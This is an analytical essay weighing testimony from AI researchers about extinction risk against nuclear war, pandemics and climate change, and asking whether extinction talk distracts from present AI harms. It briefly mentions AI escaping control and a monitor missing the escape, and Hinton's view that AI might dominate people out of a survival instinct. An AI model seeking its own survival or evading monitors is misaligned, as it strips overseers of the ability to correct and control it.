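Several of Anthropic's researchers have less to gain from the company's image than its founders do. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned after three years of pretraining research at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* quotes him as saying that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up shares worth millions of dollars. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, now of the AI Futures Project, risked losing about $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to promise not to criticise the company.

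Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, publicly agreed with Coxon but stayed at the company. In a post that Curi and colleagues quote, he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" do so. That admission is better evidence than his percentage because it describes something he is well placed to know and it embarrasses his employer. No experiment or calculation produced the 10 percent.

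Joe Benton, who had left Anthropic's safety team two weeks earlier, vouched for Hubinger's sincerity. Benton (2026) wrote in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that Hubinger had worked on these problems for almost a decade, since long before language models made money, and that many former colleagues were terrified of the systems they were building. Benton was about to join METR, the independent evaluator, so he had a professional interest in arguing for outside checks, but no obvious reason to invent his colleagues' fear.

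People who leave have their own motives. Umoh points out in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous. They’re also trying to win it* that the longer people take part in something they later call dangerous, the harder it is to tell principled dissent from a wish for absolution. People who stay may also be worried. Coxon told *Time* that many of his colleagues had resigned themselves to the race and tried to do their own work as safely as possible. An outsider therefore cannot assume that employees who stay think the danger is small.

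### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have more scientific standing than any of the founders and no AI product to sell. Alexander describes both as independent of the big companies, though Hinton worked at Google until he left in 2023 to speak about the danger. Hinton calls his estimate of the risk a gut feeling, and it has varied. On one occasion he gave a range of 10 to 50 percent. Benthall reports that in a BBC interview in September 2026, Hinton argued that AI might dominate people out of an instinct to survive, and said that anyone who wondered what it is like not to be the most intelligent species should ask a chicken. The comparison assumes that AI would treat people as people treat chickens, which is much of what the two sides dispute.

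Bengio's account of how he changed his mind is more informative. In *‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*, Bengio (2026) admits that he played down colleagues' arguments for years because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that others would prevent it, until ChatGPT made that too hard to believe. His story suggests that AI scientists' interests usually push them to underestimate the danger, so a reversal by someone so invested in the field deserves more attention than a warning from a lifelong critic.

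Bengio now has an interest on the other side, because LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build safer AI, recently received a commitment of more than $200 million from Canada and Germany and hopes to raise billions. In his letter, he asks company researchers to leave their jobs and notes that groups like LawZero need people. He is also unpersuaded by the founders, although Altman and Amodei gave speeches to the UN Security Council very similar to his. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he complained that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but offer no convincing technical solutions.

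### Who ends up working on AI

Counting how many experts warn of danger can mislead, even if they are all honest, because people choose their jobs partly according to what they already believe. Imagine 1,000 AI researchers, of whom 300 fear a catastrophe and 700 do not. If 40 percent of the worried group and 2 percent of the others go into safety research, about 90 percent of safety researchers will be worried. If 10 percent of the worried group and 30 percent of the others go to work on AI products, only one in eight of those product workers will be worried. A journalist who interviewed the safety researchers would report near agreement that AI is dangerous, and one who interviewed the product teams would report the opposite. Even a survey of all 1,000 researchers would not establish which group was right.

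Job changes widen the gap. When a worried engineer resigns, as Coxon did, the remaining product team is slightly more confident overall, and the number of critics grows. The public is also more likely to hear about a famous scientist who becomes alarmed than about one who gradually stops worrying, because the latter usually doesn't make news.

Founders of safety-focused AI companies are also a self-selected group. Someone who thinks AI is harmless has no reason to found one, and someone who thinks disaster is almost certain should not build AI at all. That leaves people who believe AI is very dangerous but that a careful company can manage it. We would therefore expect the head of a company like Anthropic to take Amodei's position, whether or not it is true. His claim that good choices can make the risks "very small" needs the most independent support, because he could not justify his work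 without it.

### How to weigh what they say

A sensible rule is to give testimony weight when the speaker has seen something relevant that others have not and had reason to keep quiet about it. By that rule, a founder's testimony can deserve weight on some subjects but not others.

Founders and their staff are close to indispensable as sources on how fast AI is improving, because only they see unreleased models and how much of the research AI already does. They also profit when investors expect rapid progress. Their claims are a good reason to investigate, and their measurements deserve belief to the extent that outsiders can check them. METR's report, for example, greatly strengthened the evidence for Amodei's September claim of faster progress. His forecasts of what AI will do in two years deserve less trust, since access to today's models gives him only a limited view of later ones.

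The most valuable testimony about the likelihood of a catastrophe concerns particular faults, such as a model escaping, a monitor missing the escape, or nobody having a plan for the next stage. Company researchers know about such faults first-hand and usually have reasons to hide them. Their estimates of the overall probability of catastrophe deserve much less weight, because that probability also depends on how governments, attackers and the rest of society will behave. Warnings from people who work together or have read the same books should not count as independent confirmation.

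The founders have no special expertise in ranking AI against other risks. Legg came close to admitting this in 2011, when he said he knew little about the pathogens he ranked second. Benthall points out that the usual stories of extinction by AI depend on facts from other fields that AI researchers have not established, such as whether anyone could make a virus that kills everybody. Virologists and nuclear strategists likewise lack the expertise to judge AI. The founders' opinion that AI comes first should therefore carry no more weight than that of any other well-informed person.

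## What is the case for putting nuclear war, pandemics or climate change first?

Specialists in nuclear weapons, infectious disease and climate have evidence that AI safety researchers lack, such as arsenal counts, death tolls and long temperature records. They can believe that AI is dangerous and still think that their own subject is better understood and will suffer if money and attention move elsewhere.

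### Weapons that already exist

Nine countries had about 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. SIPRI estimates that between 2,100 and 2,200 of them were on missiles at high alert. One bad decision or mistake could be enough for these weapons to cause a catastrophe, without anyone inventing anything new.

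The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) uses declassified documents to reconstruct one such mistake. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a large incoming Soviet strike. The same picture appeared at the headquarters of the US bomber force and at the Pentagon's command centre. NORAD sent up ten fighters, and the aircraft from which the president would direct a nuclear war took off without him. Officers called off the alert when satellites and radars showed no launches. Staff had been testing a computer with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation had somehow reached the live display. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the fault.

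More false alarms followed within seven months, and the Pentagon blamed two of them on a 46-cent computer chip. Messages normally reported "000" missiles, but the computer replaced some of the zeros with twos. Bomber crews started their engines. During one of the alarms, an assistant called Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at 3 a.m. and told him that 2,200 missiles were coming. Brzezinski was about to wake Carter, who would have had three to seven minutes to decide whether to retaliate, when the assistant called again to say that other systems showed no missiles. The National Security Archive places this exchange in November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980.

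The defence secretary, Harold Brown, warned Carter to expect more false alerts, but assured him that the people reading the data would prevent any irreversible action. But Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, thought officers might have gone further if the alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. If, to use invented numbers, a false alarm had a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a war in calm times and a 1 in 100 chance in a crisis, one alarm in a crisis would be as dangerous as a hundred in calm times.

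Researchers disagree about how many incidents count as close calls. In *Too Close for Comfort*, Lewis and Pelopidas (2014) found at least 13 cases since 1962 in which countries nearly used nuclear weapons, according to the University of Bristol's *Report reveals 13 'disturbing' nuclear near-misses*. The Lancet Commission counted 21, but over a different period.

### Why nuclear specialists are more worried in 2026

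Crises involving nuclear powers have become more common. In January 2026, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists moved its Doomsday Clock four seconds closer to midnight, the closest it has ever been (*It is now 85 seconds to midnight*, 2026). The clock symbolizes how near humanity is to destroying itself, and a board of scientists and policy experts sets it each year. The Bulletin pointed to three conflicts in 2025 that could have escalated: the war in Ukraine, 88 hours of fighting between India and Pakistan, and Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities. The board does not estimate probabilities, so the clock cannot show whether nuclear war is more likely than an AI catastrophe. The board's statement also covers AI, mainly because AI could help people design pathogens, spread disinformation and make military decisions.

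New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Russia offered to keep to the treaty's limits for another year and that the United States never formally replied. Russia says it will stay within the limits as long as the United States does. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators on New START, warned senators that if both sides began adding warheads to their missiles, Russia could pull ahead.

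Diplomacy has not filled the gap. On 19 November, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls this useful but far too little, because the main nuclear powers have held a similar dialogue since 2010 without tangible results. There are still no negotiations on reducing weapons. The total number of warheads has fallen since the end of the Cold War, but SIPRI expects it to start rising. China has about 620 and could have more than 1,000 by 2030. The United States has also cut funding for the offices that would help carry out a new treaty, according to *The Aftermath*, an analysis by the Federation of American Scientists.

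### How many people would starve

Hunger might cause most of the deaths from a nuclear war. Burning cities would send up soot, some of which could reach the stratosphere, where rain cannot wash it out. That soot would block sunlight for years and ruin harvests far from the fighting. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) cites projections that between 260 million and 5.3 billion people could lack enough food two years after a war.

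The low figure is for a war in which India and Pakistan use 100 weapons about the size of the Hiroshima bomb, killing 27 million people directly. The high figure is for a war in which the United States, Russia and their allies use 4,400 larger weapons, killing 360 million directly. The number of people without food is roughly 9 to 15 times the number killed by the explosions. But these projections assume that countries stop trading food. If countries shared food equally and wasted none, and people ate the crops now fed to animals, the same models suggest that everyone could survive a war involving 500 weapons.

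*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (National Academies, 2025), a review requested by the US Congress, found large uncertainties at every step from the explosions to the effects on harvests. The review committee thought countries would be more likely to use about half of their arsenals than all of them, and did not estimate how many people would starve. Scientists broadly agree that a large amount of soot in the stratosphere would cool the Earth, but they disagree about how much would get there. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) observes that researchers at universities and civilian agencies tend to expect severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons tend to doubt it. A United Nations panel should report on the subject in 2027.

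Even in the worst of these projections, some people survive, especially in Australia and New Zealand, where food losses would be much smaller. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) suggests that the United States could feed its population with factory-made food if farming failed completely. The study focuses on the United States because it is among the best-prepared countries, and a country that had just fought a nuclear war would have fewer working factories.

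### Would $10 million do more for nuclear safety?

Another reason for private donors to consider nuclear work is that so few of them fund it. The MacArthur Foundation, which once supplied about 45 percent of the field's funding, has withdrawn. Charitable funding is now about $50 million a year, compared with the $1.85 billion expected for AI safety in 2026. An extra $10 million would therefore increase funding by about 20 percent for nuclear work, but only about 0.5 percent for AI safety.

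The table applies the formula for comparing risks to these sums. It assumes that each doubling of effort removes the same share of either risk, which nobody has shown.

| Risk estimate | Counting charitable money only | Also counting $2.5 billion of US government non-proliferation spending |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, existential catastrophe | AI does 3 times as much good | AI does 140 times as much good |
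| Tournament experts, extinction | Nuclear does 6 times as much good | AI does 7 times as much good |
| Superforecasters, a tenth of humanity killed | Nuclear does 64 times as much good | Nuclear does 1.4 times as much good |

The right column is fairer if private money simply adds to what governments already do, and the left is fairer if private groups do something governments do not, such as pressing them to negotiate. Advocates helped persuade the US government to pursue New START, but they have failed to secure a successor. Given these figures, a donor who cares mainly about preventing mass death could reasonably fund nuclear work first, but one who accepts Ord's estimates should still prefer AI safety.

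### Diseases with a death toll

Pandemic specialists can point to catastrophes that have already happened. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed perhaps 50 million people, HIV has killed more than 40 million, and COVID-19 probably killed more than 20 million. The chance of another pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 within ten years is roughly one in four.

Experts also know a good deal about what works against pandemics. Companies produced several COVID-19 vaccines in under a year, when a vaccine had usually taken a decade or more. Laboratories can now read all the genetic material in a sample of wastewater, which could reveal an unfamiliar virus before doctors notice any patients. Early warning is valuable because outbreaks grow exponentially. If cases double every three days, health officials who find an outbreak three weeks sooner catch it seven doublings earlier, when there are 1/128 as many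 cases.

Cleaner indoor air would help limit an outbreak even before anyone detected it. COVID-19 spread surprisingly little on aircraft, partly because their ventilation systems filter the air well. Offices and schools could install similar filters, or ultraviolet lamps that kill germs. These measures work against pathogens that nobody has seen before. They also reduce colds and flu, so they would be useful even if the next pandemic never came, whereas much AI safety research is useful only if the danger is real.

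Governments have nevertheless cut back. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists calls the rapid decline of American public health capacity perhaps the most immediate biological concern. In August 2025, the US health department cancelled 22 projects to develop mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. Two of the fastest COVID-19 vaccines used the same technology. Restoring a programme that worked is a more predictable use of money than trying to solve a problem for the first time.

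This record mostly covers natural pandemics. An attacker could try to engineer a pathogen with traits that rarely occur together in nature, such as a long period of silent spread and a very high death rate. Nobody has released a pathogen like that, so there is no base rate for estimating the probability of a release.

Mirror life has even less precedent. The molecules in living things have a particular handedness, like gloves, and immune systems and predators recognise them partly by shape. Bacteria built from mirror-image molecules might evade the usual controls on their growth, spread through every ecosystem and kill people, animals and plants. Scientists from nine countries warned of this in December 2024 and urged researchers never to create such organisms. The remedy is unusually simple, since people only have to refrain from making them, but governments have not agreed how to ensure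 this.

The case for work on engineered pathogens and mirror life, like the case for AI safety, depends on reasoning about something that has not happened. Wastewater monitoring and clean air would help against both natural and engineered pathogens, but they might do little against mirror bacteria that had already spread through soil and water.

### A harm that is already under way

Climate scientists can measure the danger from climate change directly. Carbon dioxide in the air has reached 150 percent of its preindustrial level, and 2024 was the warmest year in a 175-year record. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that heat has killed more than 60,000 people in Europe in three of the past four years.

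They also understand the basic physics well enough to write it in one line:

eventual warming ≈ sensitivity × log₂(C/C₀)

C is the concentration of carbon dioxide, C₀ is its preindustrial level, and sensitivity is the warming that a doubling would eventually cause. If sensitivity is 3°C and the concentration stayed at today's 150 percent of the preindustrial level, carbon dioxide alone would eventually warm the planet by about 1.8°C.

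Delaying emissions cuts makes climate change worse by a predictable amount. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, estimates that every trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide adds about 0.45°C of warming. People emit roughly 40 billion tonnes a year, so another decade at that rate would add about 0.18°C. This warming would last for centuries unless people removed the carbon from the air. A ten-year delay in cutting emissions is therefore certain to do damage, while a similar delay in AI safety work might do no harm or might be catastrophic.

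Most assessments still rate human extinction from climate change as unlikely, partly because the worst cases now look less probable. The IPCC used to estimate that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would eventually warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C, with about a one in six chance of more. Its estimate is now 2.5 to 4°C, with a 95 percent chance of less than 5°C. Emissions are also on course to stay well below the highest of the IPCC's older scenarios, which many of the most alarming predictions relied on. Even severe warming would leave some regions where people could live and grow food, and it would happen over decades, giving people time to move and adapt.

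These reasons are weaker for the indirect effects of climate change. Failed harvests and mass migration could make wars more likely, including nuclear ones, and climate models do not predict how governments would behave. A climate specialist can also object that extinction is the wrong test for a danger that is already killing people. But climate work already attracts more than a trillion dollars of investment a year, so an extra $10 million would be a far smaller proportional increase there than in any of the other fields. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists mostly blames governments for the lack of progress, especially the Trump administration for attacking renewable energy. A donor may therefore achieve more by supporting better policy than by paying for another wind farm.

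### Should proven dangers come first?

Those who would put nuclear war, pandemics or climate change first can all object that money should go to dangers with established mechanisms and proven remedies before it goes to AI, a danger that people have inferred by argument.

Exceptional opportunities are rare, so when an analyst rates one project far above all others, the rating is often wrong. The less reliable the method, the more a careful donor should adjust the estimate towards the value of a typical project.

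Suppose, with invented numbers, that projects typically differ from the middle project by a factor of 10 in either direction. An analyst rates a vaccine project at 30 times the middle one, using a method that is typically wrong by a factor of 2. The same analyst rates an AI project at 1,000 times the middle one, using a method that is typically wrong by a factor of 100. If both the projects and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the adjusted rating is:

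adjusted rating = first ratingʷ, where w = 1 / (1 + e²)

Here e is the base-10 logarithm of the typical error, so it is about 0.3 for the vaccine project and 2 for the AI project. The adjusted rating is as likely to be too low as too high. The table also gives the average, which is higher because each project has some chance of doing far more good than expected.

| Project | First rating | Typical error | Adjusted rating | Average |
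|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | 30 | Factor of 2 | 23 | 28 |
| AI safety, weak evidence | 1,000 | Factor of 100 | 4 | 33 |
| AI safety, better evidence | 1,000 | Factor of 10 | 32 | 119 |

With weak evidence, the AI project falls from 33 times the vaccine project's rating to about a sixth of it. A donor who wants to be fairly confident of doing good should choose vaccines. A donor who cares only about the average result has almost no reason to prefer either, because the AI project still has a small chance of doing enormous good. Better evidence puts the AI project ahead for both donors, unless it also lowers the project's initial rating. The objection is therefore a sound reason to demand better evidence about AI, but it cannot settle the ranking permanently.

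The objection, applied strictly, would also have blocked early work on almost any new danger. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that gases used in spray cans would destroy the ozone layer, although nobody had observed this damage. The United States banned most of those sprays in 1978, seven years before British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica. If the government had waited for that report, far more of the gases would have entered the air.

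But people remember the warnings that came true. Bostrom was already calling molecular nanotechnology a grave danger in 2003, and more than twenty years later nobody has built the weapons he described. Molina and Rowland's warning was also easier to check than his, because other chemists could test the reactions in a laboratory. Early warnings deserve more money when researchers can check some of the steps leading to the predicted harm.

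The case for AI risk no longer rests on argument alone, because researchers can now check some of its steps by studying real incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face. The evidence is still weaker than the evidence for pandemics.

The objection that AI's worst case is unproven also applies to parts of the rival causes. Nobody has observed a nuclear winter, a mirror organism or warming severe enough to threaten extinction. A donor who refuses to fund AI safety for this reason should also refuse to fund work on those three. That would mainly leave work on natural pandemics, the ordinary damage from warming and accidental nuclear war.

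Proven remedies are harder to find than established mechanisms. Vaccines and clean energy clearly work, but nobody can prove that arms control has prevented a war or that safety research will keep a very capable AI under control. The case for putting nuclear war first is therefore stronger on mechanism than on remedies. By the objection's standard, pandemic preparedness has the best claim to come first, because we know how pandemics cause harm, the remedies work, and preparedness gets much less funding than climate work.

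### Does one risk have to come first?

Spending on any one risk has diminishing returns, so a large enough budget should cover several risks even if one matters most.

When budgets are large, uncertainty about which problem is more important strengthens this argument. Imagine that AI safety and pandemic work each receive $1 billion a year. A planner knows that each doubling of effort is worth 4 points on the more important problem and 1 point on the other, but thinks the two are equally likely to be the more important one. The table compares giving all the new money to AI safety with dividing it equally between them.

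| New money | All to AI, if AI matters more | All to AI, if pandemics matter more | All to AI, on average | Divided equally, in either case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 13.8 points | 3.5 points | 8.6 points | 12.9 points |
| $10 million | 0.057 points | 0.014 points | 0.036 points | 0.036 points |

With $10 billion, dividing the money achieves 50% more on average than giving it all to one cause, and avoids the worst result. With $10 million, dividing it makes almost no difference to the average, because neither half is large enough to use up the best opportunities, though it still removes the risk of putting everything into the wrong cause. A small donor who cares only about the average can therefore give everything to a favourite cause, but a government or a very large foundation should not.

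Another reason to spread money across several risks is that expertise disappears when funding stops, and maintaining a small field costs much less than rebuilding it in a crisis. Some nuclear specialists had to find other careers after the MacArthur Foundation withdrew its funding. If the United States and Russia decide to negotiate in 2028, they will need people who know how to count warheads and verify cuts, and nobody can train them in a few months.

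Careers are harder to divide than budgets. Someone who splits every week between pandemics and AI may never become an expert in either. Personal skills also matter more in choosing a career than in choosing where to donate. Suppose a newcomer does three times as much good in AI safety as in arms control. An experienced treaty lawyer who is ten times as effective as a newcomer in arms control, but no more effective than a newcomer in AI safety, should stay in arms control. A student with no experience in either field should probably choose AI.

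80,000 Hours asks where an extra year of work would achieve the most, which is the right question for one reader. But if a thousand readers joined AI safety organisations, they would nearly double the number of people working there, and the next reader to join would add less. An organisation that influences thousands of careers should therefore recommend a mixture of problems to work on, as a government would.

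A government has further reasons not to choose a single risk. It has to watch for outbreaks and maintain its nuclear safeguards whatever it thinks of AI, because private groups cannot do these jobs for it. Many useful measures also take little money from work on other risks. The Arms Control Association wants the five main nuclear powers to freeze their arsenals, which would cost far less than expanding them, and banning the creation of mirror life would be cheap. These measures compete with AI safety mainly for leaders' time.

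Most of the money that could pay for AI safety is outside vaccine and climate budgets. SIPRI cites an estimate that the Golden Dome, the Trump administration's planned missile defence system, will cost $1.2 trillion. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists expects it to encourage an arms race in space. A thousandth of its cost would be $1.2 billion, about two-thirds of the charitable funding expected for AI safety this year.

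## Does concern about extinction draw attention from harms already happening?

AI has already harmed people. American police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after facial recognition software wrongly flagged her as a carjacking suspect. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed news coverage that included her case and reports of mortgage software that discriminated against non-white applicants. Many researchers who study such harms object that talk of extinction uses up the attention, money and legislative time needed to fix them.

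### What extinction might crowd out

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in Noema magazine by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, described how concern about extinction could draw attention from other problems. Governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many risks, and people copy one another in deciding what to worry about. The essay predicted that this would take away from work on climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration, and, within AI, from work on jobs, privacy, biased decisions and the use of AI by authoritarian governments.

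Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, argued in her 2023 book *Unmasking AI* that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention" (reprinted in AIPressRoom's *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*). She told Strickland, in *5 Questions for Joy Buolamwini*, that AI can also kill people slowly, by denying them health care, housing or work. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton business school professor, worries most about jobs. In *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (Mills, 2026), he agrees that people should worry about the apocalypse, but wants policy that encourages companies to use AI to help workers instead of replacing them.

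On the day the extinction statement appeared, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) that a global priority had to be urgent as well as important. They thought most signers expected runaway AI to require a scientific advance that nobody could foresee. They said any signer who thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone should have been shutting down data centres. This argument about urgency is weaker now that some forecasters expect AI to outperform the best AI researchers in 2027. Their other argument, which does not depend on timing, was that a society unwilling to deal with the AI risks it already faces was unlikely to deal any better with future ones.

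Fear of extinction could increase the total attention that AI receives, so present harms might not lose attention even though attention is finite. Suppose a legislature spends 100 hours a year on AI, all of it on present harms, and extinction then takes up a fifth of its AI time. Present harms would get more than their original 100 hours if the total rose above 125, and fewer if it stayed below that.

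Evidence about attention can show whether concern about extinction displaces other problems, but whether it should depends on the size of the risks. Richards and colleagues consider extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely, so they think most of the attention it gets is wasted. Someone who puts the chance at 3 percent might want legislators to shift some of their time to it from present harms.

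### Does reading about extinction lower concern?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about AI as an existential threat makes individuals less concerned about its present harms. Their three online experiments, run between February and June 2024, had 10,800 participants (9,300 American and 1,500 British). Some participants read five headlines and short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ only in topic.

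Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the average rating. "Unclear" means the change could easily be due to chance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses.

| What participants rated | First test | Repeat in June 2024 |
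|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12, unclear |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36, unclear | +0.07, unclear |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, unclear |

The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, but there is no consistent evidence that they made people worry less about immediate harms. Participants in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. Only the fall of 0.42 points in the bottom row favours the distraction objection, and it just missed the usual threshold for significance and did not recur in the larger June sample. The June result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a small distraction effect remains possible but a large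 one looks unlikely.

The experiments do not settle whether concern about extinction distracts from present harms, although *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on LessWrong, takes them as proof that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Participants could rate one danger 9 out of 10 without lowering their rating of any other, but a legislator who spends a week on one bill cannot spend that week on another. Five headlines are also far less exposure than years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether concern about extinction diverts funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

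Campaigners have found that extinction does not hold the public's attention well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that messages about it have not produced lasting mobilisation, and that concern rises more when people hear about lost jobs and damage to relationships and mental health. If so, warnings about extinction are unlikely to draw the public's attention from present harms, though they may still appeal to officials and donors.

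### Searches, news and grants after 2023

Extinction by AI suddenly became front-page news in the spring of 2023, which offers a natural test. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) draws on an analysis from late 2023 that looked for a fall in attention to present harms after that spring. The analysis compared Google searches, new policies, grants and the Twitter followers of prominent critics. It also considered whether climate change had distracted people from other environmental problems.

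Searches for most of the critics, their organisations and the harms they study held steady or rose. The analysis also used a statistical model to separate interest in extinction from interest in AI generally. In that model, when searches about extinction rose by one standard deviation (a measure of their usual variation), searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by about 0.3 standard deviations and searches for copyright fell by about 0.3. Most other effects were indistinguishable from zero. Several critics also gained Twitter followers faster than before.

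The analyst, who worked in AI governance and was closer to the people worried about extinction, called each piece of evidence weak. The model assumes that no outside event affected both kinds of search, which is almost certainly false. For example, a lawsuit over training data could raise interest in copyright regardless of what people thought about extinction. The analysis also ended only months after the burst of publicity, too soon for many funders to have changed their plans.

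Extinction does not seem to have dominated later news coverage. Allaham and colleagues used an AI model to classify the harms in 12,385 articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. In the United States, 37 percent of the articles mentioned social, economic or environmental harms and 31 percent mentioned misuse. Only 20 percent mentioned failures of AI systems, a category that covers both extinction and ordinary unreliability. The sample leaves out articles behind paywalls, and the totals do not show whether coverage of present harms fell after the spring of 2023.

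### Have donors moved their money?

Early grants show no sign that groups working on present harms lost funding. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after extinction risk had received a surge of publicity, it gave the League $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, but did not say when they would spend it.

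AI safety has nevertheless attracted much larger sums. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which disputes one of the main arguments for existential risk, notes that the Future of Life Institute alone received more than $600 million. Charitable funders expect to give AI safety about $1.85 billion in 2026, roughly nine times the total that the ten foundations pledged. Work on present harms may therefore receive a shrinking share of donations to AI causes, even if the amount grows.

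Global health funding has not visibly fallen either. Coefficient Giving, the largest donor to AI safety, also committed $1 billion to GiveWell, which expects its grants to more than double in 2026. But a donor can divert money from global health without cutting its existing grants. If bednets save a life for every $4,000, the $1 billion or more that Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI safety this year could in principle save 250,000 lives, although the cost per life would rise as the best opportunities ran out. The published totals don't show how much of that money would otherwise have gone to global health.

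The clearest diversion is in careers, and it was deliberate. The founders of 80,000 Hours at first favoured global health, but the organisation now puts AI first, so some of its readers have presumably gone into AI safety instead of medicine or development. Nobody has measured what those readers achieved or what they would have done otherwise, so it is unclear whether the change was a loss.

Experts can also neglect a present harm for reasons unrelated to extinction. *Brainrot* (2026) argues that people's loss of skills and addiction to AI get too little attention. It suggests that companies concentrate on risks that are already covered by law, affect profits or are easy to identify. Hate speech fits those criteria better than a slow decline in a student's ability to write. If this explanation is right, the companies' researchers would not start studying addiction just because all talk of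 extinction ended.

### What legislators worked on

American states provide the best evidence on laws because they have passed so many. Before legislating, many set up committees to study AI. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) examined all 18 reports these committees had published. Eleven discussed discrimination or toxic content, and eight discussed worsening inequality or job quality. About one in six mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm. None mentioned AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's, whereas almost half of the academic papers used for comparison did.

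The committees did neglect harms, but mostly because they focused on benefits, not extinction. For example, they discussed what AI could do for health care in more depth than what could go wrong there. Industry also had a large say that didn't depend on concern about extinction. Of the 35 outside participants who informed New Jersey's committee, 19 came from companies and three from civic groups.

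State AI bills show a similar pattern. About 8 percent concern AI safety and frontier models, while about 30 percent concern employment, health and high-risk automated decisions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025).

*Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) reports that states had enacted 109 AI laws that year by 1 July. Fourteen regulated companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, and at least six restricted how health insurers use AI. On frontier models, Connecticut had enacted only whistleblower protections, and a broader Illinois bill had passed the legislature but was not yet law.

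Efforts to address extinction risk and present harms can advance together. In 2025, California and New York passed both the first major state laws on frontier models and the first laws on companion chatbots. California had given priority to addressing present harms in 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

Babwah Brennen describes a "near total collapse" in 2026 of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination, an important present harm. *Most States Are Regulating AI Despite President Trump’s Opposition* explains that a law Colorado passed in 2024 required companies to protect people from discrimination by AI used in areas such as hiring, housing and health care. The state's legislators cut the law back sharply before it was due to take effect.

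Concern about extinction is a poor explanation for any decline in state legislators' attention to discrimination, since states passed so few laws about extinction. A more likely cause is pressure from the Trump administration, which threatened to challenge state AI laws but said it would spare those on child safety. States then passed many more chatbot laws, many of which protect children. If another issue displaced discrimination on legislators' agendas, it was probably also a present harm.

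Counting laws doesn't show how much attention legislators give each kind of harm, because one disputed bill on frontier AI may take more of their time than ten narrow ones. There is stronger evidence for the objection in diplomacy. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four discussions about risks covered subjects related to extinction, and only one covered democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers argued that existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms.

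### A danger that lets companies choose their rules

The objection is hardest to answer when it is about which kinds of rules companies face rather than how many. A company whose software discriminates can be sued today, whereas a rule about superintelligence costs it little until it builds one. The company therefore gains if legislators concentrate on superintelligence, even if the public stays just as worried about discrimination.

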